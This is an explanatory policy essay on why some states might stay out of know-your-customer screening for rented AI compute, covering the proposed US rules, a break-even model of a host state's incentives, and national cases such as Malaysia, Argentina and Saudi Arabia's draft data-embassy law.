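# Why states might stay out of customer screening for computing power to attract data centres

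## What customer screening is and how a state can stay out of it

Under customer screening, a company that rents out computing power must identify its customers and their owners, keep records on them, report some of them to a government and refuse others. Banks have had a similar duty for decades, called know-your-customer (KYC), and the proposals for AI borrow the name and much of the procedure. A state that hosts data centres can leave screening out of its law, or apply it loosely, while other states apply it. If data centres or their customers come to that state for this reason, it is a compute haven, a term modelled on "tax haven". AI policy researchers disagree about how likely this is and how much harm it would do.

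### From the chip to the customer

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model for users. Nvidia designs its chips and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them. The chips go into a data centre, whose owner supplies the land, power, cooling and network connections. A compute provider operates the chips and sells access to them over the network, usually by the hour, which is called infrastructure as a service. The owner and the provider are often the same company. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) put the combined share of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud at about two-thirds of a world market of roughly $180 billion. Some capacity is sold through resellers, who rent it from a provider. The customer may be in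 a different country from everyone else in the chain.

Proposals for AI regulation keep returning to compute providers because they are the bottleneck in this chain. Heim, Fist and colleagues point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that large training runs need many thousands of chips in one place, that few companies can supply them, and that those companies already meter their customers' use for billing. They see four roles for providers: securing models against theft, keeping records, verifying who customers are and what they do, and enforcing rules by cutting customers off. Screening covers the last three. A provider can also end a customer's access at any time, whereas a chip seller has almost no control over chips once they have left the country.

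### The procedure, step by step

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out what a provider would do to screen customers. Its scheme is a convenient starting point, although governments have since taken other approaches.

To decide which customers a provider must screen, Egan and Heim would set a threshold for the total number of computing operations, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4. A provider can work out a customer's total from the chip-hours it bills, without looking at the customer's code or data. Later the same year, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) backed a threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order on AI. By their estimate, finishing a run of that size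 in 60 days takes at least 48,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak speed. That is about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $350 million at their price of $5 an hour, so a provider would be unlikely to overlook such a customer. For customers whose use grows towards the threshold, Heim and Egan suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of it, and ending access at 100 per cent if the checks are still incomplete.

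The provider next verifies the customer's identity. The customer supplies its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, list of directors and tax number, and the provider checks these against government registers. The provider then identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Egan and Heim take their definition from American financial rules and count anyone with substantial control or at least 25 per cent of the ownership. The provider records each owner's name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. Without this step, the scheme would be much less effective against restricted customers (those that the rules would refuse, or allow only with a licence), since they can rent through a shell company whose papers are all in order.

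The provider also asks what the computing power is for and whether the customer will sublet it. The answers are hard to check. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data, but they can still see the general pattern of activity. Heim and Egan note that a training run keeps most of its traffic inside one cluster of chips, while a model serving the public sends a steady stream of data out to many addresses.

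The provider also keeps records of the customers it served above the threshold and those it turned away. It reports customers who fit a profile that the government has defined: a place on a sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, or a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. The requirement to refuse customers is narrower. Egan and Heim wanted providers to refuse above-threshold computing power to companies on the Entity List, the American register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods, unless the company had such a licence. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, arguing that American providers would lose market share while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere.

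A customer can try to stay below the threshold by splitting one project among several providers. Bank customers did the same with their transactions once American banks had to report those above $10,000 a day, and bankers call it structuring. Computing providers can detect split projects only by sharing information with each other, which competition law may restrict. A provider in a state outside the scheme has no duty to share it.

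### What became of the American proposal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed to turn part of this into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers of any size, but not American customers, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. If many people in a foreign jurisdiction used American cloud services for hacking, or resold them to hackers, the Secretary of Commerce could have penalised the jurisdiction by restricting accounts from there.

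Allison and Triolo expected final rules before the end of 2024, but none appears to have followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025. A second tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists no event after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024 and gives the rule's status as "processing consultation". The US government has since taken a different approach with a chip-licensing rule of November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers are to obtain records of how foreign data centres check their customers under this rule.

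There is less evidence about screening duties elsewhere. Egan and Heim reviewed the positions of likely partners in 2023 and described no such duty. The European Union's draft AI Act would have required makers of large models to assess risks, Britain wanted to avoid burdening those deploying AI, and Japan saw no need yet for further regulation. A year later, Heim and colleagues counted China, the EU and Britain among the jurisdictions trying to impose new reporting requirements on AI firms and compute providers. Laws have changed since, and neither account establishes who has a comparable duty today. Some newer measures are close to screening but don't amount to it. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.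 Those disclosures would not show who rents the machines.

### Two aims that pull apart

Supporters of screening have two aims. The first is to deny computing power to rival states. American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), those companies appeared free for some years to rent the same chips in data centres outside China. Screening would close that gap. The second aim is to detect dangerous training runs by any customer, foreign or domestic, so Heim and colleagues wanted the American scheme to cover domestic customers too, which the 2024 proposal did not. For this second aim, it may be enough to report customers without refusing them service.

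Denying access and detecting the largest runs call for different thresholds. The November 2026 rule, written to deny access, applies above a capacity that The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, equates to about 750 H100s. At the speed Heim and Egan assume, 750 chips would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, so a scheme meant only to detect the largest runs could ignore a customer with that many.

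The two aims, denial and noticing, also fail in different ways when a state stays out. Denial fails when the state's data centres serve a restricted customer. Noticing can fail even without one, because a respectable developer from a friendly country may train a model there without any other government hearing of it. The aims also appeal to different governments. A host state on good terms with Beijing has little reason to help deny Chinese firms computing power, but it might want warning of a dangerous model. Allison and Triolo thought China itself was more likely to accept screening as part of a multilateral safety arrangement than as a demand from Washington.

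### Who can claim authority over a rented chip

Suppose an American cloud company fills a hall in a Malaysian data centre with Nvidia chips and rents them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm. Several governments could claim some authority over that contract, each based on a different connection to it.

Because the data centre is on its territory, Malaysia can license the building, send inspectors and demand records on every customer, whatever the nationality of the companies involved. No other government can enter the building without Malaysia's consent.

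The United States is the home state because the provider has its headquarters there, and the 2024 proposal relied on this link. Companies and others who commented on an earlier draft disputed how far the link extended, arguing that a "United States person" should not include an American provider's foreign subsidiaries. Another weakness, according to Heim and Egan, is that American providers could restructure and transfer their overseas data centres to foreign companies that American rules do not reach.

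Washington also has a link to data centres abroad as the supplier of their chips. Export law can attach conditions to a chip that bind its owner abroad, as the November 2026 rule does. This link survives a change in the data centre's ownership, but its legal basis is less secure for computing services than for hardware. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that earlier official guidance placed the provision of computational capacity outside the export regulations.

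The last link is the customer's nationality. China could require its own firms to report what they train abroad. Other states can use nationality as the test for refusing customers, but they then have to decide whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Singaporean or Chinese. The November rule uses the nationality of the ultimate parent.

A host state that stays out of screening gives up only the first of these links. Other governments keep control of the rest as long as the provider or the chips are American.

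### Four ways of staying out

The simplest way for a state to stay out is to pass no screening law. Providers on its territory can then choose what to check, which in practice means whatever they need to get paid. The United States was in this position when Egan and Heim wrote, as American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. A state without a screening law is a haven only if other states enforce stricter rules.

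A state can also join a screening scheme and then not enforce its rules. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports. Nobody was trying to make the United States a haven, so neglect can have the same effect as a deliberate decision to stay out. Neglect is also harder for outsiders to spot than a missing law. To address this, the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of jurisdictions whose safeguards fail, and its members apply extra checks to customers from those places. Egan and Heim wanted a similar body for computing power.

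Exemptions are harder to judge, since every workable scheme has some. The American proposal would have exempted a provider from the identity checks if it showed that it followed good security practice, and some commenters objected that this defeated the purpose. A host state could exempt resellers, state-owned companies, or a company's use of its own chips. Heim and colleagues say a scheme must cover this last case, or AI firms will relabel their work as internal. A threshold set far above any run the country's data centres could carry out is also an exemption, though it looks like a technical detail.

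The last way is to screen properly but not share the results with other countries. Governments can have good reasons for this. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French experts warned President Macron about the American plan, citing privacy, trade secrets and the risk that it would "reinforce American dominance". They suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected information on agreed terms. A state that refuses even this can still turn away a restricted customer, but large projects become harder to notice. If a developer splits a project across three countries and one doesn't share its records, the other two may each see a run of unremarkable size.

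### The worry and the sceptical reply

The compute-haven worry is that screening drives away the customers it is meant to monitor. Heim and colleagues say that the success of their scheme "hinges on its multilateral adoption", because AI work could otherwise migrate to jurisdictions with less oversight. Egan and Heim expected a scheme run by the United States alone to push customers who value privacy towards jurisdictions with lighter regulation. Some who commented on the American plans said that foreign customers threatened with restricted accounts might move to providers with headquarters elsewhere. The worry is also that a host state gains investment by staying out of screening, and so has a reason to keep staying out. These writers were all forecasting from incentives, and did not report a case of a data centre that had moved to escape screening.

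Even Heim and Egan, who use the phrase "regulatory flight", think that data-protection laws and the need to be near users will limit it in the immediate term. American companies dominate the cloud, so a purely domestic American scheme would still have a wide reach for now. For a customer with nothing to hide, compliance also costs little compared with a bill of hundreds of millions of dollars. It would file ownership papers that its bank already holds. A state without screening would be left with restricted customers and the unusually secretive, who may bring too little business to support an industry. Heim and Egan do not expect these limits to last indefinitely. If monitoring showed developers leaving American providers for laxer places, they would consider tighter export controls on the chips themselves.

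## What a host state gains and risks by staying out

Sceptics expect a state without screening to attract too little business to support an industry, but even a little business can be worth having if the government risks nothing by taking it. The main risk is that the United States cuts off the state's supply of AI chips in response. The small model below compares the gain with that risk, using invented numbers only to illustrate which quantities matter.

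### A break-even model

Let V be the yearly local benefit (wages, taxes and payments to local firms) from customers who would pass screening. Let H be the yearly local benefit from the haven trade, meaning the business a host state gains only because it does not screen. Running a screening regime costs C a year. If the state stays out, the supplier state responds by cutting off its chips with probability q, and the host then loses a share m of both V and H.

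A state that joins gets V − C. A state that stays out gets (1 − qm)(V + H) on average. Staying out is therefore the better choice when

q < (H + C) / (m(V + H))

The numerator is the haven trade plus the saved cost of the regime, which the state gains by staying out if nobody reacts. The denominator is what it loses if the cut-off comes. The table gives the break-even value of q for three states, with C set at 1.

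| V | H | Stay out if q is below (m = 1) | Stay out if q is below (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 41% | 82% |
| 95 | 5 | 6% | 12% |
| 0 | any amount | always stay out | always stay out |

When m is 1 and C is small, the break-even chance is roughly the haven trade's share of the total benefit. The first state gets two-fifths of its benefit from the haven trade and can tolerate a 41 per cent chance of losing everything. The second has a large ordinary industry, so a 6 per cent risk cancels its gain. The third has no ordinary customers to lose, so staying out leaves it with zero at worst, while joining would cost it 1 a year and bring in nothing.

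The value of m could be below or above 1. A cut-off that spares some data centres, or leaves installed chips running, removes only part of the benefit, which puts m below 1. The American rule of November 2026, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists import restrictions among the possible consequences for countries that "tolerate evasion". These would hurt exporters who have nothing to do with data centres, so the loss could exceed everything the data centres bring in, putting m above 1. If m is 1.5, the first state's break-even chance drops to 27 per cent.

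The states with the least to lose are therefore the most willing to stay out, but they are often the least able to profit from it. If a country has no ordinary data-centre customers, the reason is usually that it lacks dependable power, good network links or courts that investors trust, and restricted customers need those things too. Such a country also has no stock of chips, so it needs a first delivery, which the supplier state can refuse. An established host can keep running its existing machines after a cut-off. For many of the states with the least to lose, H is also zero, and their absence from a screening scheme does no harm until somebody builds there.

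### Where the gain comes from

Screening itself creates the haven trade, because when most providers have to turn a customer away, the remaining ones can charge that customer more. In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, a study of how financial rules spread between countries, Simmons (2001) gives the familiar example of economic sanctions, where a ban on supplying a country raises the returns to anyone willing to defy it.

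Many potential customers for AI chips are in this position. The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips after Washington tightened its controls on China. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, much of it for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and other Chinese companies. He was probably counting planned projects, since *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, puts the country's capacity at no more than one gigawatt at the end of 2025.

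Little of this was haven trade in the strict sense, because American providers had not turned ByteDance away. Patel also named it as a top customer of Oracle and Google. His account is evidence of how much business could become haven trade if most hosts refused it, but not of how much any one host would win.

Sparing providers paperwork adds much less. MeriTalk reports that the US Commerce Department conceded its 2024 proposal would impose compliance costs on at least some providers. In banking, Simmons cites an industry estimate that the American system for reporting cash transactions, then the largest in the world, cost up to $136 million a year. The country's financial sector produced about $1.3 trillion in 1998, so the reporting cost was about 0.01 per cent of its output. Reporting cash transactions is only one of a bank's duties, but the full cost could be many times higher and still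 be small. In the model's first case, setting C to zero lowers the break-even chance by only one percentage point.

V and H include only what stays in the country, which is far less than the investment governments announce. AMRO estimates that Malaysia captures about 30 per cent of the value added from capital spending on its data centres, mostly through construction. On a $1 billion project, that would be roughly $300 million, earned once. Most of the equipment, including servers and their chips, is imported. The local share is probably lower for an AI data centre than for an ordinary one, because chips make up more of the cost. The local share of operating expenses is higher, at about 70 per cent, and consists mainly of rent and utilities. Once operating, most sites have only 30 to 50 permanent jobs.

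Malaysian officials think data centres should not be judged by the number of jobs they create. Tengku Zafrul, chairman of the country's investment agency, compared them to a motorway, which nobody values by its number of toll collectors, according to Business Today's *Data Centre’s Indirect Economic Contribution Much Greater, Says MIDA Chairman* (2026). In The Star's *Data centres generate wider indirect economic spillover benefits* (2026), he says the government imposes local-content conditions of "up to 40 per cent", a ceiling that could mean much less in practice. National statistics give him some support. Services grew by 5.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of demand from data centres, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2026). An industry association expects data centres to produce $10.2 billion of economic output a year, but 9DASHLINE's *Malaysia's gamble*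 finds little transparency about how their operations would generate that amount. The trade ministry has counted 3,693 skilled jobs since 2021, according to a written reply to parliament reported in MAYCHAM's *MITI*.

A low local share barely changes the odds a government should accept, because some of the revenue from the haven trade is also spent on imported chips. If the first state keeps only 30 per cent of both V and H, its break-even chance moves from 41 to 43 per cent. It then has much less at stake either way, so other considerations can more easily decide the matter. The premium that restricted customers pay goes first to the compute provider, which is often a foreign company, and tax incentives may leave the state with little of it. The provider can therefore have a stronger interest in the haven trade than the government whose law allows it.

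### Why the host feels little of the harm

The model leaves out any damage that restricted customers do with the computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security fears that they will use it for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. These threaten the United States and its partners more than the country hosting the chips. In *Offshore*, an early essay comparing AI regulation with offshore finance, Nussbaum (2023) imagines a firm that wants to swing an election in a neighbouring country with machine-written falsehoods. Its home country forbids this, so the firm works through a holding company in Bermuda and a rented data centre in Brazil. Brazil therefore earns rent from an operation whose harm falls on another country.

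Suppose the haven trade in the model's first case did damage worth 200 a year, and the host bore one per cent of it. The host's gain from the trade would fall from 40 to 38 and its break-even chance from 41 to about 40 per cent, while the rest of the world lost 198. The difference would hardly matter to a government that considers only its own interest. Such a government would have more reason to worry about a dangerous AI model whose effects could reach everyone, but it would still bear only a fraction of the expected loss.

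According to Simmons, whether smaller financial centres copy the rules of a dominant one depends on whether copying is good business for them and whether a refusal hurts the dominant centre. In practice, the dominant centre is the United States, often acting with Britain.

Her example of a rule that countries copy because it is good business is the requirement that banks hold enough capital to absorb losses. Other banks regard a bank from a loosely regulated country as risky, so strict rules help a bank compete. Countries that had no part in drafting the 1988 Basel standard and no obligation to follow it adopted it anyway. By 1994 all 129 countries in a survey by the Bank for International Settlements had some capital requirement, and 92 per cent reported a method like Basel's. International bodies had little to do beyond giving information and technical help.

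Rules against money laundering spread very differently. Strict reporting rules in the United States made bank secrecy elsewhere more lucrative, and bankers in Liechtenstein called even mild duties to report suspicious activity a direct threat to the country's competitiveness. Other countries' refusal to copy the rules also hurt the United States, because laundering supports crime there. Simmons finds that these rules spread only under political pressure, much of it through the Financial Action Task Force, and that their spread was still far from complete by 2001.

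Customer screening for computing power looks more like the second case. A bank cares whether its trading partner is solvent, but a company renting chips gains little when its provider checks the other tenants. Pressure from the companies that sell the chips could make screening good business. The November rule presumes that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre will not hand over information about its customer checks, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre that wants more chips then has a reason to screen even if its government has no interest in the harm.

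Simmons was writing about finance, where a small, poor country could try to start an industry with easy incorporation rules and no duty to record large cash transactions. A compute haven also needs hardware from abroad, so the foreign power that wants screening has more to withhold. But she concedes that it is hard to say in advance how much other countries' refusal will harm the dominant centre. The same is true of AI, so a host will find it hard to predict how strongly Washington will react.

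### Motives that have nothing to do with investment

Some states would stay out even if H were zero, most plainly because their administration is weak. AMRO describes the rules for data-centre investment in Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam as more fragmented than Malaysia's. Indonesia has no single office for approvals, so even welcome investors must deal with several agencies. A government with that difficulty would probably also struggle to trace the beneficial owners of a foreign customer. It might sign a screening agreement in good faith and still fail to enforce it.

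A state may also stay out to remain neutral between the United States and China. AMRO attributes Malaysia's boom partly to its appeal as a "neutral destination" for investment from both sides. A Malaysian law that made providers refuse Chinese companies would damage that position, and China might retaliate. The model includes a penalty for staying out but none for joining. If China's displeasure cost the first state 10 a year after it joined, its break-even chance would rise from 41 to 51 per cent. A government may also accept some economic loss to protect the diplomatic value of neutrality.

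Confidentiality law can keep a state out of an agreement that its government would like to join. Simmons describes a March 1996 agreement among 49 exchanges and clearing houses and 14 regulators to share information about risky trading. Japan's authorities could not sign because national rules did not allow it. Italy's regulators signed, but its stock exchanges could not. Neither country was trying to attract dubious traders. A state with strict data-protection or trade-secrets law could likewise be unable to share records of who rents its chips.

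Governments also distrust rules that others have written. Simmons notes that smaller financial centres may have had no real say in decisions that changed their whole situation, and that many would have preferred no new rule. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to use AI rules to promote their own national interests, which makes international harmonisation harder. Like the French experts who wrote to President Macron, a host may therefore suspect that screening serves American dominance as well as safety.

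Concern for reputation gives states a reason to adopt screening. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) finds that large banks and regulators in poorer countries have strong incentives to adopt international standards because they want to look good to investors and foreign regulators. Data-centre hosts may have similar incentives. AMRO says that investors' confidence in Malaysia's legal enforcement, especially on data privacy, has helped make it a major hub. A reputation as a haven could put that at risk.

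A government's motive for staying out affects what would change its mind. A threat to cut off chips can work on a state that stays out to win business as a haven. A state that lacks trained inspectors needs money and technical help, which a threat doesn't provide. A threat may also confirm the suspicions of a state that already sees the rules as an instrument of American power.

### Uncertain threats, short horizons and rival hosts

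q is the hardest number for a host to estimate because American policy has changed so much. In 2025 Washington dropped its rule on the spread of AI chips, and for about eighteen months nothing replaced it. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the Bureau now claims renting such chips to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, which may surprise companies that took its earlier silence to mean the practice was allowed. WilmerHale sees signs that the American government was split over whether to issue the rule. The firm also notes that the Bureau had supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

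An earlier American threat to cut off foreign firms came to little. Simmons recounts that in 1988 Congress empowered the president to shut foreign banks out of the American clearing system if they would not agree to record large cash deposits. The US Treasury opposed the measure, and some feared that foreigners would build rival clearing systems or retaliate against American banks. A chip cut-off has similar drawbacks, since American companies would lose sales and the host would have a reason to buy Chinese chips. Still, q should rise with H. Simmons argues that a dominant centre will spend as much on pressure as avoiding the harm is worth to it, so a large haven trade is more likely to draw a response than a small one.

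Joining may not secure a state's chip supply either, although the model assumes it does. The November rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American parents. According to the National Law Review, officials will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, but will still decide case by case. If a state that joins still faces a 20 per cent chance of losing its chips, the break-even chance rises from 41 to 53 per cent in the first case and from 6 to 25 per cent in the second. An established host has much less reason to join if joining does not secure its supply.

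A government with a short horizon also has more reason to stay out. Most of the jobs a data centre creates come before it opens, as AMRO notes, so a government can benefit from the construction and leave the penalty to its successors. If the first state were certain to be cut off completely, but only after three years, staying out would bring in 300 over those three years and nothing afterwards, while joining would bring in 59 every year. A government that looks five years ahead would do slightly better by staying out (300 against 295), but one that looks six years ahead would do better by joining. The November rule shortens the delay somewhat, because data centres already serving restricted customers on a large scale must obtain a licence within 90 days. But the consequence the Bureau names for failing to do so is future export restrictions, and chips already in the building may go on earning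 money for some time.

H also depends on how many rival hosts stay out. If one haven would earn 40 from restricted customers, four similar havens might earn 10 each, or less if they compete on price. With V still at 60, the break-even chance falls from 41 to 16 per cent. Conversely, each host that joins a screening scheme improves the terms for those that remain outside. Simmons saw this in money laundering, where jurisdictions with lax checks could extract more from their clients as fewer such jurisdictions remained. The last holdout therefore has the most to gain, but Washington can also single it out most easily.

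Nussbaum expects competition for investors to produce at least some race to the bottom. Simmons thinks a dominant centre will not take part, though smaller jurisdictions may still race among themselves. Much depends on whether Washington would punish several hosts at once, which would hurt the United States more than punishing one. Suppose q, the chance of punishment, is 50 per cent for a lone haven but only 10 per cent for each of four. The lone haven does better to join in screening, because its break-even chance is 41 per cent. With four havens the break-even chance is 16 per cent, so they do better to stay out together. The same four governments could therefore all join or all stay out, depending on what each expects the others to do.

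## How states compete for data centres, and whether lax oversight is part of the offer

Governments compete for data centres mainly with tax relief, quicker approvals and access to electricity. GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* compares this with the way small countries once used low taxes to attract banks and offshore finance. Offshore centres also offered secrecy about who their customers were, and countries that host data centres might offer the same to customers for computing power. Argentina's president has come closest to this by promising not to regulate AI at all.

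### Tax relief and its conditions

Thailand exempts data centres from corporate income tax for eight years if they use power and water efficiently and bring the country benefits such as training or research. Other data centres that its Board of Investment approves get five years, according to an article on Mondaq. In both cases the relief cannot exceed the value of the investment. Until July 2025 every approved data centre got eight years, so Thailand tightened its terms during a boom. The board approved data-centre projects worth 746 billion baht that year, 40 per cent of all the investment it approved. The new terms don't seem to have deterred investors, though some will have applied under the old ones.

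India has directed its tax relief at computing for export. An opinion article in Mint describes a 21-year tax carve-out for certain foreign cloud companies that serve customers abroad from Indian data centres. It is meant to assure them that using a data centre in India will not in itself expose them to extra tax. The companies may sell to users in India only through Indian resellers, which could discourage investors, according to the article.

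Many American states exempt servers and other data-centre equipment from sales tax. At a tax rate of 6 per cent, a company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $60 million, and it saves again when it replaces them. If the site had 30 to 50 permanent jobs, as most data centres in Malaysia do, the exemption on the first round of purchases alone would cost the state $1.2 million to $2 million per job.

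Trinidad and Tobago is at a much earlier stage. In July 2026 its government signed two memorandums of understanding on data centres, which AP's *Trinidad and Tobago signs agreements with US companies that pave the way* (2026) calls the first of their kind in the Caribbean. The accounting firm Ernst and Young is to seek partners for a 300-megawatt data centre, and Hummingbird AI Holdings, a Florida company, is to study a 150-megawatt site. The government expects over 5,000 jobs, but that figure includes jobs at a steel plant covered by a third agreement. AP mentions no tax terms or promises about customer checks.

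Trinidad and Tobago attracts data centres with its natural gas, which generates nearly all its electricity, and its several undersea cables, according to GZERO Media. The government has not offered to skip reviews, and said it would examine environmental, technical and regulatory concerns before any construction, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Govt says AI Data Centre concerns will be addressed* (2026). The prime minister's office said that the American government had helped bring the parties together, so the country is probably not looking for customers whom Washington wants to exclude.

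### Why lax screening is a different kind of offer

Tax relief makes every customer more profitable. A fast permit or grid connection lets the data centre start earning sooner, which can be worth more than the tax relief. At the price of $5 an hour per chip that Heim and Egan used in 2023, 10,000 H100s in constant use would bring in about $438 million a year, so connecting them six months earlier would bring in as much as $219 million more. Britain now offers priority grid access in designated "AI growth zones", according to Frontier Economics' *The choice of locations for data centres and AI* (2025).

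Not screening customers, by contrast, is valuable mainly for attracting those who want to avoid screening. Counting tax exemptions or fast-track permits is therefore almost no help in predicting how many states would become compute havens.

A government can cut a data centre's taxes and still require it to identify its customers. It could even make the tax relief depend on those checks, as Thailand already makes it depend on efficient use of power. Brazil's scheme, Redata, requires companies to use mostly renewable energy and to set aside some computing capacity for Brazilian science, according to Letra P's *Súper-RIGI*. Requiring customer checks would be no stranger than these conditions, though a government competing hard for investment might hesitate to require them if other countries don't.

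### Argentina's promise not to regulate AI

President Javier Milei told the US Chamber of Commerce in late 2026, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence." AP's *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* reports that he presents this as an advantage over the European Union and the American states that have adopted AI rules. He is explicitly offering investors light oversight, along with a large tax cut.

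The tax cut is part of a bill known as the Súper RIGI, which extends an existing incentive regime for large investments. Projects worth at least $1 billion in AI and other new industries would pay 15 per cent corporate income tax, compared with 25 per cent under the existing regime. Impacto Castex's *El Senado dictaminó el Súper RIGI y modificó el proyecto* adds that the bill would remove import duties on a project's equipment and set employers' payroll contributions at 10 per cent. Senators signed a committee report in favour on 20 November 2026, but the full Senate had yet to vote. The report added requirements that a company submit a technical study showing that its project would not endanger natural resources or other people's access to electricity and water, and that it spend at least 20 per cent of its investment on local suppliers if they are competitive.

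Another part of the bill, a 30-year guarantee of legal stability, could make customer screening harder to introduce later, though it was written to reassure investors about taxes. During that time Argentina could not change tax, currency, economic or environmental law in ways that hurt an approved project's profits, according to El Destape's *El Senado avanza con el Súper RIGI*, an article hostile to the bill. Foreign tribunals would hear disputes. If a later government required data centres to refuse some customers, an investor could argue that this was a change in economic law and demand an exemption or compensation, though it isn't clear that the argument would succeed.

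Milei's promise matters more for detecting dangerous training runs than for denying computing power to China. If Argentina has no AI rules, a developer could train a very large model there without having to tell the Argentine government. But Milei could refuse to regulate AI and still help enforce American export controls against the Chinese companies that Washington wants to exclude. He is an ally of President Trump, and AP found records of a data-centre developer seeking talks with Argentine officials about investments backed by the American government. AP does not quote Milei on customer checks.

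The promise has not yet brought much construction. OpenAI and a local company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent in October 2025 for a data centre of up to 500 megawatts, according to Página/12's *El megaproyecto que tiene OpenAI para desarrollar en la Patagonia*. Perfil's *Elon Musk, el empresario más favorecido por el super-RIGI* found little public progress since. A Polish company, Green Capital, plans a $3 billion site in Patagonia but has no customer for it. AP does not expect building to start there until about 2028. Argentina still lags its neighbours as a location for data centres.

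Economic instability is probably a large part of the reason companies have held back from building data centres in Argentina. Perfil reports that Amazon Web Services nearly built in Bahía Blanca in 2018, but withdrew because of inflation and the exchange rate and went to Chile instead. But the lack of rules may itself be a drawback. A senior Argentine official told AP that companies were waiting for the government to settle whether they may train AI on copyrighted works and send personal data abroad. Some investors are also waiting for the 2027 presidential election, because another president might undo Milei's reforms.

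### Whose law would apply in a Saudi data centre

Saudi Arabia has proposed something quite different from deregulation. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would let foreign law govern some of the data centres on Saudi soil. Lawyers call such a site a "data embassy". The draft has three versions, which CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) and Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describe:

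- In a private hub, a foreign government runs its own data centre for its own use, under its own law and with immunities similar to an embassy's.
- In an extended hub, a company runs the data centre under the law of a foreign country, whose government guarantees that the company complies. This and the private hub both require an agreement between the two governments.
- In a virtual hub, a provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia serves foreign customers. It can designate the law of the country where a customer is domiciled or incorporated, and that country's courts and authorities then have exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's software and data.

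Screening in an extended hub could therefore be stricter than Saudi law requires. If the foreign country required its compute providers to check their customers, that duty could apply inside the Saudi data centre, and the foreign government would be responsible for compliance. The foreign country would then have Saudi Arabia's formal consent to its rules, which states usually lack when they apply their rules abroad.

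A virtual hub would be easier to abuse. Which foreign law applies depends on the customer, and incorporation in a country is enough to bring in its law. A Chinese developer with a subsidiary in a state without AI rules might therefore have that state's law applied to its models. The provider would need to know where the customer was incorporated, but could learn this without identifying the beneficial owner. The law firms' summaries do not mention a duty to look further.

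The Saudi authorities could still act against a customer's use of a virtual hub if they reasonably considered it harmful to the kingdom or to any other state. The cabinet could also end any hub arrangement to protect national security, giving customers at least 120 days to move their data elsewhere. These powers would let the government stop a dangerous project it knew about, but would not by themselves help it find one.

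Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, which adds that the draft does not regulate AI despite its title. The draft's stated purpose is to attract foreign governments and companies that want their own law to protect their data. That appeals to customers with strict rules at home, such as European companies, at least as much as to those trying to avoid such rules.

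### Do stricter rules drive data centres away?

The worry about compute havens assumes that data centres, or their customers, leave places with strict rules. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, studied a different kind of rule, laws that limit sending personal data abroad. They found no sign that data centres left countries after these laws were tightened, and in some countries more opened.

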